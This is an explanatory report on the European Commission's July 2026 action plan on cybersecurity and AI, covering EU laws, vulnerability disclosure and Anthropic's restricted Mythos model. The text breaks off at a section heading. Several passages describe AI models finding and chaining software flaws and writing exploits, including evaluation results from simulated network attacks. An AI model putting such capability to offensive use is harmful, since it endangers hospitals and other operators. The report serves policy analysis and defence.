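# The European Commission's Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence (July 2026)

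## What the action plan is and who carries it out

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a twelve-page policy document on how the most advanced AI models affect the security of Europe's computer systems. The Commission, the European Union's executive branch, adopted it in Strasbourg on 7 July 2026 as COM(2026) 577. The Commission addressed it to the European Parliament, the Council (where the governments of the member states sit) and two advisory committees. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy, presented it to Parliament the same day (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*).

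By July 2026, AI models had become good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to alarm governments, and the strongest models came from American companies. Europeans could use them only as long as the companies and the US government allowed it. In June 2026, the United States had cut off access to two of them for more than two weeks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says in *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* that this added urgency to a European debate that had already run for months.

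### A plan without legal force

The plan is a communication, which the Commission generally uses to present new policy programmes, according to *Atypical acts*, a guide on the EU's official legal website, EUR-Lex. The guide places communications in a group of instruments that developed through practice. They are not mentioned in Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which defines what regulations, directives and decisions, the EU's binding laws, each do. EU Monitor's *Communication* adds that the measures in a communication should have no direct effect on member states.

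A company or government that ignores the plan breaks no law. Virkkunen said at the launch that no new legislation would accompany it (Tar, 2026, *EU cybersecurity, AI action plan focuses on implementation, not new legislation*; The Record, *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*). The Commission would concentrate on existing EU rules.

The plan's wording is often stronger than its legal effect. The Commission writes that member states "must" carry out the NIS2 Directive, an EU law on the security of critical sectors, but that duty comes from the directive itself, which bound them before the plan existed. Elsewhere the Commission only encourages them, for instance to have private security firms scan for flaws at the EU's expense, and a government that does nothing risks nothing worse than criticism. The Commission also states that its planned guidance on access to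 restricted models will bring no new obligations for AI companies. The Commission can use a communication to commit itself publicly to spending money and using its existing powers by dates that others can check.

The plan has three pillars. Pillar 1 covers frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models available or under development. The EU wants to evaluate these models before release and give European organisations access to them for defensive work. Pillar 2 is about preparing those organisations for AI-powered attacks and getting software flaws fixed faster. Pillar 3 is about supplying European AI tools for cybersecurity and, in time, European frontier models.

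Each pillar ends with three numbered key actions, nine in all. Five are due in the last quarter of 2026, two begin in the third quarter, one is dated 2027, and one, on computing power, has no date. A further chapter, on cooperation with partner countries and NATO, has no key actions.

### Flaws, fixes and the race between them

A simple example can illustrate most of the plan's security vocabulary. A patient logs in to a hospital website to look up an appointment and opens a page whose address ends in 1042. The patient changes the number to 1043 and sees a stranger's appointment. The programmer made the server check that a visitor has logged in, but forgot to make it check whether the appointment belongs to that visitor.

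The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone can attack. An exploit is the code or method used to attack it, here a script of perhaps ten lines that counts up from 1 and saves every page. A patch is the change that removes the flaw, here one added condition. The same terms apply to flaws in operating systems or network equipment, though those are usually much harder to find, and an attacker may have to combine several of them.

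Suppose the patient is honest and wants the flaw fixed. Publishing it immediately would alert criminals as well as the hospital, but telling nobody would leave it open for the next person who tries 1043. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it, then publishes it once a fix exists or a deadline passes. Without a deadline, the manufacturer could ignore the report indefinitely.

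Attackers can still exploit a flaw after the patch comes out. If two hundred hospitals run the same software, each has to install the patch, often after testing that it breaks nothing else. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find where the missing check was. The danger to a hospital that has not yet installed it may therefore rise on the day the patch comes out. Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*, reported that 45 percent of the IT service providers in a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency took more than three months to patch critical systems.

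AI makes the early steps faster and cheaper. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said that advanced models can create exploits in minutes or hours. She also said that a major vulnerability can cost more than one million euros on the grey market, the semi-legal trade in undisclosed flaws, while an AI model needs only computing power. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings, since the grey-market price also covers exclusivity and reliability.

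A manufacturer can use an AI model to find a missing check in its code before selling a product, and a criminal can use the same model to find it afterwards. The Eclipse Foundation's *Frontier AI and the next phase of software vulnerability defence* says the most capable models can now help discover flaws, work out whether someone could exploit them and, increasingly, write patches. The first two abilities are directly useful to attackers, and a patch can also help them by showing where the flaw was.

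Once a flaw is found, defenders have more work to do than attackers. An attacker needs an exploit that works against only one hospital, while defenders have to write a patch, distribute it and get it installed in all two hundred. The Commission therefore argues that AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws more than their repair, which gives attackers a structural advantage. There is some evidence that repair is getting faster too. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that average repair times fell by roughly 47 percent in 2025 as AI-driven scanning spread. But the average can fall a long way while a large group of organisations remains slow, and attackers can target those organisations.

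Defenders may be able to find and repair many flaws first if they get a powerful model some months before criminals have anything comparable. This is why providers use structured access, giving a restricted model only to selected users on set conditions. It is also why European officials cared so much about who was on the list. The Commission expects this head start to end as freely available models catch up and give criminals access to similar capabilities.

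### Who does what

Most of the bodies in the plan can advise, test or pay. Only a few can compel anyone.

The Commission proposes EU laws, manages much of the EU's budget and enforces certain rules directly. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can use the Act to request information about a model, request access to evaluate it and require its provider to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover and, as a last resort, require it to withdraw the model from the EU market.

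Before its AI Act powers took effect, the Commission was already citing them in its dealings with Anthropic, the American company whose restricted model, Mythos, European authorities wanted to examine. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if needed, IAPP reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The powers cover access for supervising providers. For a power company that wants access to scan its own systems, the plan offers guidance that providers may choose whether to follow.

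ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, is based in Greece. ENISA (2026) describes its work as offering guidance, tools and resources against cyber threats. It cannot fine a company or order a hospital to install a patch. The Commission nevertheless gives it a part in six of the nine key actions, so delays at ENISA would delay much of the plan. ENISA is to help write the guidance on access to restricted models and issue advice on AI-powered attacks. It is also to organise help for the volunteers and small teams who maintain important open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

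CERT-EU is the cybersecurity service for the EU's own institutions and agencies. It helps them prevent attacks and respond to those that succeed. In April 2026 it published advice to defenders on how AI was changing the effort needed to find vulnerabilities, which the Commission cites as the kind of advisory it wants more of. Under the plan, CERT-EU helps the institutions harden their networks so that they can set an example, and it may also help open-source projects.

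The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, is to work with ENISA to build a secure platform where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can try out AI models on security tasks. The Commission suggests that the Centre could upgrade a platform it already runs. ENISA, in coordination with the Centre, would decide who gets access.

Some of the money for cybersecurity projects passes through the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, which publishes calls for proposals. Companies, universities and public bodies apply. A call it opened on 1 September 2026 offered up to 96 million euros, according to the Centre's *New ECCC call for proposals under the Digital Europe Programme is open* (2026), and one of its topics was security tools that rely on AI. Under the plan, the Centre supports a competition for AI systems that help repair flaws.

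The 27 member states have the most direct control over the systems that need protecting. They write NIS2 into national law, and their authorities supervise the operators of power grids, hospitals and water supplies. They also set national policies on how people who find vulnerabilities should report them. They exchange information in the NIS Cooperation Group, a forum of national governments, the Commission and ENISA, and the Commission wants them to assess there how well critical infrastructure is prepared. Virkkunen pressed them on NIS2 in particular at the launch. Much of Pillar 2 depends on their response, because a regional hospital has to install its own patches and only a national authority can require it to.

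### Timeline, April to December 2026

- **7 April:** Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to its restricted model Mythos Preview for defensive security work.
- **19 May:** The main political groups in the European Parliament warn against dependence on foreign AI models. Four of them call for a dedicated European strategy, as Agence Europe, in *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*, reports.
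- **29 May:** Anthropic and the Commission meet in San Francisco, and Anthropic then offers access for ENISA. The EU first has to set up security safeguards, according to Digital Watch, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.
- **3 June:** The Commission presents its Tech Sovereignty Package, a set of proposals to reduce Europe's reliance on foreign technology.
- **Early June:** Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public.
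- **12 June:** The US government imposes export controls on both models, and they go offline worldwide. Fable 5 had been public for three days, by the count of CEPS (2026), in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI*.
- **30 June:** The United States lifts the controls.
- **7 July:** The Commission adopts the action plan.
- **2 August:** The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models begin.
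- **10 September:** The Commission confirms that ENISA has access to Mythos 5 and is testing it, as The New Indian Express (2026), in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, reports. Bertuzzi had written in July that ENISA already had access to Mythos, probably on the strength of the agreement in principle from June.
- **10 November:** ENISA warns that AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).
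- **31 December:** The quarter ends in which five of the nine key actions fall due.

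## The EU laws already in place before 2026

The action plan relies on five EU laws adopted between December 2022 and December 2024. The AI Act covers companies that develop AI. The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices, and NIS2 covers organisations that run essential services. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets separate rules for finance, and the Cyber Solidarity Act funds shared detection and emergency help.

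In the plan, the European Commission calls this framework "robust to technological and threat developments", provided that governments and companies implement it effectively. Nobody could have tested that claim by July 2026, because the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, and the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act would not apply for another seventeen months. The Commission was also still urging member states to write NIS2 into national law, almost two years after the deadline.

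| Law | Whom it binds | Main dates | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Providers of models on the EU market | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and sellers of software and connected devices | Reporting from 11 September 2026, all duties from 11 December 2027 | 2.5% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
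| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors | National laws due in October 2024 | At least 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million for "essential" organisations, 1.4% or €7 million for "important" ones |
| DORA | Financial companies and their critical technology suppliers | 17 January 2025 | National rules for financial companies; daily penalties of up to 1% of average daily turnover for critical suppliers |
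| Cyber Solidarity Act | Mainly EU and national authorities | 4 February 2025 | None |

Where the table gives both a percentage and an amount in euros, the limit is the higher of the two. Under NIS2, each member state may set a higher limit.

### Which models the AI Act covers

An AI system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and other companies may build it into their own systems. According to *Article 53* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, all providers of such models must document how they trained and tested the model, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

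The Act is much stricter about general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model.

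A model that let one criminal break into hundreds of hospitals would probably meet this definition, but one that writes slightly better phishing emails probably would not, since much older models also write phishing emails.

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk in either of two cases. The first is that the model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The second is that the Commission decides the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

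The threshold is based on the computing that went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. Their statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assumes that only about 5 to 15 providers should have these duties. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

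The threshold can also miss a capable model, and this error matters more for cybersecurity. A company might train an efficient model specifically to find software flaws, using fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission could still designate it, but only after someone noticed how capable it was.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The version reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman includes an exception for trade secrets and other confidential information.

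Open-source models are normally exempt from two of the documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. The provider of an open model that poses such a risk has the same duties as Anthropic or OpenAI, even though it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. This could become important if open models catch up with the restricted ones in hacking ability, as the Commission expects.

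### What providers of the most advanced models must do

Providers of models with systemic risk have four main duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces in full:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it cause harm;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, selling it or using it;
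- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The law does not specify how many tests are enough or when a risk is too high. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets its duties by other adequate means.

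Signatories must always consider four specified risks, one of which is cyber offence. Its description covers automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation and lower barriers for attackers, which fits the models of 2026 well. For each risk, a signatory defines measurable levels of capability, at least one of them above what the model has already reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error, and may proceed only if it is. Because signatories choose and apply the levels themselves, one in a hurry has an obvious temptation to set generous levels.

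The action plan cites three provisions of the Code, and its measures on evaluation and access build on them:

- **Measure 5.1** lists examples of safety measures, among them structured access, which a provider can widen in stages as it learns how people use the model.
- **Appendix 3.5** requires tests by qualified, independent outside evaluators. A signatory may skip them if the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. A public call open for 20 business days counts as a search.
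- **Measure 7.4** covers the report on each model that signatories send to the AI Office. They must attach any available reports by outside evaluators, or justify having used none.

The exception for a failed search for an evaluator could greatly weaken the requirement if few evaluators qualify. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets.

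Signatories must give the AI Office a complete report by the time they place the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if they first send an interim version. Another exception allows redactions where national security laws that bind the signatory require them. This matters because Europe depends on American companies, which could leave out findings about their models' hacking ability if US law required it and still comply with the Code.

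### How the Commission can enforce these duties

Providers had a year to adjust before the Commission could enforce the rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year as time to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission would normally start by requesting documents. If those are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The office can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, and its request for access must give reasons and a deadline.

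On 20 July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) clarified how far this access extends. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the learned numbers with which anyone could run a copy. It can also ask to use the infrastructure that hosts the model, with the same access as the provider's employees, and can make the provider switch off logging so that it cannot watch the tests. Outside experts may do the work, but the Commission must consider whether they had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. This requirement protects the experts' independence but may exclude some of the most experienced people.

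Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.

These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act also allows fines for refusing access or giving misleading information. A company with a turnover of 50 billion euros could be fined up to 1.5 billion euros. Before any fine, the company receives the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

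All this could take many months, while new models appear every few weeks. The July regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, therefore includes a faster option. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. However, Articles 92, 93 and 101 do not mention such interim measures, so a provider could argue in court that the Commission has given itself a power the Act does not contain.

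The Commission also needs people who can carry out the tests. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall, with much higher pay for technical specialists, as the UK's AI Security Institute offers. A 2026 amendment to the Act promises the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure, without giving a number.

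### What the Digital Omnibus changed

That amendment is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that simplifies and delays parts of the AI Act. Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026, the day after the Commission adopted the action plan, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change Articles 51 to 55. The start date for enforcement against providers of general-purpose models also remained 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

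The main delay concerns high-risk AI systems, a separate category of products that providers must build to withstand cyberattacks, among other requirements. The category includes AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, for example to control a water supply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the rules for systems of this kind now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI inside certain regulated products from 2 August 2028.

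The amendment also reduces some duplicate work. A high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that act's relevant conditions automatically counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

NIS2 remained unchanged. The Commission proposed amendments to it in the wider Digital Omnibus package, but White & Case reported after the package's AI part took effect that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them. The Commission also proposed changes to NIS2 on 20 January 2026, including simpler rules on which country supervises a company, according to its *EU cybersecurity policies*.

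### The Cyber Resilience Act: software makers

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most software and hardware that connects to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. Manufacturers must design their products securely and may not sell them with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must list each product's components, including open-source ones, and have a policy for coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They must also fix flaws without delay and provide free security updates, usually for at least five years.

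The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. Since 11 June 2026, member states have been able to approve the bodies that will check certain products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. For an exploited vulnerability, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller information within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix being available. Manufacturers send these reports to a national response team and to ENISA through a single platform. The remaining duties, including secure design and free updates, start on 11 December 2027.

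The reporting duty covers older products, but the Act's other requirements apply to them only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after December 2027. Much of the software in today's hospitals and factories could therefore go without the Act's main protections for years.

Manufacturers have to tell the authorities about a flaw only if they know that someone is exploiting it. AI models are likely to find many flaws that nobody has exploited yet. Keeping these flaws off the reporting platform makes some sense, because a central store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. But it also leaves the authorities without a reliable count of the flaws waiting for a fix.

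### NIS2: hospitals, power grids and the state

NIS2 covers 11 sectors of high criticality, including energy, transport, health, drinking water and public administration. It also covers 7 other sectors, including food, chemicals, waste and postal services. Organisations under NIS2 must manage their cyber risks, which includes keeping backups, handling vulnerabilities and checking their suppliers' security. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Senior managers must approve the security measures and can be held liable for failures.

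The directive requires each member state to set a national disclosure policy and to have a response team that can act as an intermediary between the person who finds a flaw and the manufacturer. The finder can ask to stay anonymous. The directive also made ENISA responsible for a European vulnerability database.

Four of the five laws are regulations, which apply directly across the EU. The fifth, NIS2, is a directive, which each member state first had to write into national law. In May 2025, the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not fully done so: Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden. Some have acted since, including Germany, whose law took effect in December 2025.

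A hospital has to follow the national law that implements NIS2. If that law is late, the hospital's regulator can enforce only older, usually narrower rules in the meantime.

### Finance and emergency help

DORA covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies, and it generally replaces the corresponding NIS2 rules for them. They must manage technology risks, report major incidents and test their defences. The larger ones must have specialists simulate an attack on their live systems, normally at least every three years. Companies that rely on a technology supplier for a critical function must also plan how to leave that supplier without interrupting their services. European financial supervisors oversee the most critical suppliers directly.

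The Cyber Solidarity Act mainly organises and funds help with cybersecurity. It supports a network of national and cross-border centres that detect threats, as well as tests of how prepared critical organisations are. It also created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of trusted private security companies that can help after a large attack. ENISA runs the Reserve with 36 million euros over three years. Member states can convert any of the companies' time not used for emergencies into preventive work, such as the vulnerability scans that the action plan encourages.

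### One flaw in hospital software

The hospitals from the earlier example can show how these laws fit together. Suppose two hundred of them buy appointment software from one company and run it on their own servers. Patients can upload referral letters, which the software reads with an open-source library that two volunteers maintain. In October 2026, a security firm examines the library with a restricted AI model and finds that an attacker could take over a hospital's server by uploading a specially prepared file.

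No EU law requires the AI provider to tell anyone about the flaw. Its duties under the AI Act concern the risks of its own model, such as how easily a criminal could use it to find the same flaw. The provider must report serious incidents, but finding a vulnerability is not one. If a criminal used the model to shut down a hospital, the provider would have to report that. The Code of Practice sets a two-day deadline for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The security firm may report the flaw through the national response team, but it has no general duty to do so either.

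Even if the firm reports it, the two volunteers do not have to write a patch, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover people who develop free software without commercial activity. The law places the responsibility on the company that used the library in a product it sold.

In October 2026, though, the company does not have to inform the authorities if nobody is exploiting the flaw, and the Act's duty to fix flaws does not apply yet. Its contracts with the hospitals may require more. Once it learns of an attack, it has 24 hours to send an early warning. If it sold the same software in 2028, it would have to fix the flaw without delay and send the hospitals a free update. It would also have to tell the volunteers about the flaw and, where appropriate, share its fix with them.

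If the software also calculated drug doses, it would probably count as a medical device. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices because the EU law covering them has its own safety requirements.

The hospitals now have a patch to install. NIS2 requires them to handle vulnerabilities as part of risk management, but it sets no deadline for installing patches. A supervisor could order a negligent hospital to act, or fine it, if the state has passed the necessary law. If attackers exploit the flaw before the patch is installed and disrupt care, the hospital has its own 24-hour deadline to report the incident. The government can ask the Reserve for help if the attack is large enough.

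In this example, the flaw could go unfixed for months without anyone breaking the law. The authorities might not learn of it until an attack, which would require both the manufacturer and the hospital to report.

### What no law provided

One of the hospitals might want to scan the rest of its software with the AI model that found the flaw. None of the five laws gives it a right to do so. If anything, the AI Act gives the provider a reason to refuse, since the Code of Practice treats limiting access to vetted users as a safety measure. Neither the Act nor the Code requires any of those users to be European, or the provider to explain how it chose them.

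The Commission also cannot order the provider to accept the hospital, since it can demand access only for its own supervision. A complaint would not help much either. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open to companies that build systems on a model, and only for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which a provider does not breach by turning down a customer.

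The Commission's position may be weakest when no European has access to a model. Many of the Act's duties depend on a provider placing a model on the market, which the Act defines as first making it available on the EU market. A provider that gives a model only to selected American companies could argue that it has not done so and that those duties therefore do not apply, even though criminals could still use a stolen copy against European hospitals. The argument might fail in court, but it gives a provider that wants to avoid European supervision some reason to deny Europeans access.

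General competition law can, in rare cases, force a dominant company to supply something that other businesses cannot compete without. Such cases often take years, and a hospital looking for flaws in its own software would be unlikely to qualify as such a business.

A hospital that got access could lose it if a foreign government ordered the provider to stop. European law leaves the hospital to prepare for this itself. NIS2 requires it to consider the risks of depending on a supplier, and DORA requires a bank to have an exit plan if the model supports a critical function. An exit plan helps only if a comparable model is available, and in mid-2026 the strongest models were American.

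The EU has a law against economic coercion, in force since December 2023. It allows tariffs and other countermeasures when a foreign country restricts trade or investment to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. An export control that a government imposes for its own national security would be hard to fit into that definition, and a tariff would not restore the hospital's access.

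## April to early June 2026: Mythos and Europe's request for access

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to organisations it had chosen for Project Glasswing. Anthropic's eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, were all American.

### What Mythos Preview could do

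According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Automated tests had run the affected line of code five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to full control of the machine.

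In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) thought the old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack. They work at Anthropic and ran many of the tests themselves.

The bigger change was in writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on flaws in the Firefox browser that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found and that Firefox's developers had since fixed. Mythos Preview turned them into working exploits 181 times. In the same experiment, Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

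Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. Other companies were working on the same improvements, so their models were likely to develop similar hacking abilities whether or not the companies wanted this. Lucilla Sioli, director of the Commission's AI Office, drew much the same conclusion in May, according to IAPP.

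Outsiders could check only some of this, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched in April and Anthropic kept the details secret. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained about the secrecy and, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI compared scores on about fifteen cybersecurity tests and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development. Both could be right, since finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws.

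On 22 May, Anthropic published a progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. In a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were high or critical. In April, Anthropic had reported that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 cases. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the result from the larger sample was clearly worse.

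Few of the open-source flaws had a patch yet. Anthropic had reported 530 serious ones to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic probably missed some patches released without an announcement. But some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

### Why Anthropic restricted it and whom it chose

Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block criminal uses without blocking legitimate security work, which often looks the same. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model first.

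In April, Anthropic gave access to the launch partners and to more than 40 additional organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered participants up to 100 million dollars in usage credits and gave 4 million dollars to open-source security groups. Open-source maintainers could apply for access, but the announcement described no procedure for European banks or governments to join.

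Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a clearer criterion in June. A successful attack on a member's code had to be potentially catastrophic, and the company estimated that a major attack on most new members could affect more than 100 million people. The criterion makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with a limited number of places. It also favours large software suppliers over the organisations that use their products, and few European hospitals or national authorities could meet it.

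### How quickly AI was getting better at hacking

European authorities could not test Mythos Preview, so they relied on the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that could. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was a step up from earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. In a paper published in May, the French cybersecurity centre Campus Cyber (2026) acknowledged Europe's reliance on AISI and accepted its finding of a real leap in performance, subject to "an independent European second opinion".

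The Commission's action plan cites a different AISI result in its first footnote. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures how long a task a model can complete alone, based on the time a human expert would need. The tasks were self-contained hacking problems, such as attacking a web application. AISI timed experts on over a third of them and asked experts to estimate the time for the rest. From each model's success rate, it calculated the length of task the model would complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

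In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which implies that the length grows almost sixfold in a year rather than slightly less than threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

AISI could not determine how much better, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit lets AISI compare old and new models, but the results understate what the new ones can do.

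The evidence for rapid growth is fairly strong. The pre-Mythos estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and data from METR, an American non-profit, implied 4.2 months for software tasks in general. The evidence that growth had sped up further came from only two models, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new trend.

AISI also ran simulated attacks on small company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. However, the model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending. The results therefore apply more to a hospital with no security staff than to a bank with people watching its systems day and night.

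### CERT-EU on the cost of finding flaws

In April, CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' own networks, published *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, which the action plan cites. It argues that many flaws survived for decades because looking for them cost too much: experts were scarce, and software companies earned more by releasing new features. AI lowers the cost so far that even an unreliable tool is worth using, since an attacker can let it fail thousands of times. In an American government competition in August 2025, AI systems from seven teams found 54 flaws in 54 million lines of code in four hours, at an average cost of about 152 dollars per task.

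Fixing flaws has not become easier at the same rate. Defenders have to check whether each reported flaw is real, and large organisations typically take 30 to 60 days to install patches. False reports add to the work. In January 2026, the maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws. In April, HackerOne, which runs such reward schemes, suspended new submissions to its programme for open-source software after AI-generated reports overwhelmed the people handling them.

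CERT-EU also cites Google's *M-Trends 2026* report, which estimates that the average time between a patch's release and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven, meaning that attacks now begin on average a week before the patch is released. The average covers only exploited flaws, so it does not mean that attackers get to every flaw first. Where they do, installing patches faster cannot prevent the first attacks. CERT-EU therefore recommends switching off unneeded internet-facing services, dividing networks so that an intruder cannot reach everything, and improving intrusion detection, as well as installing critical patches within days.

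Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CERT-EU had built its own system from publicly available AI models. Several AI agents, each specialising in one kind of flaw, examine a running application and its source code. They share their findings, test whether a flaw is exploitable and write a patch. CERT-EU says the system consistently found real flaws in production-grade software, but it published no success rates or costs, so the system can't be compared with Mythos. The experiment suggests that European defenders could do useful work without Anthropic's permission, though CERT-EU points out that a well-resourced attacker could build the same system.

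### Talks without access

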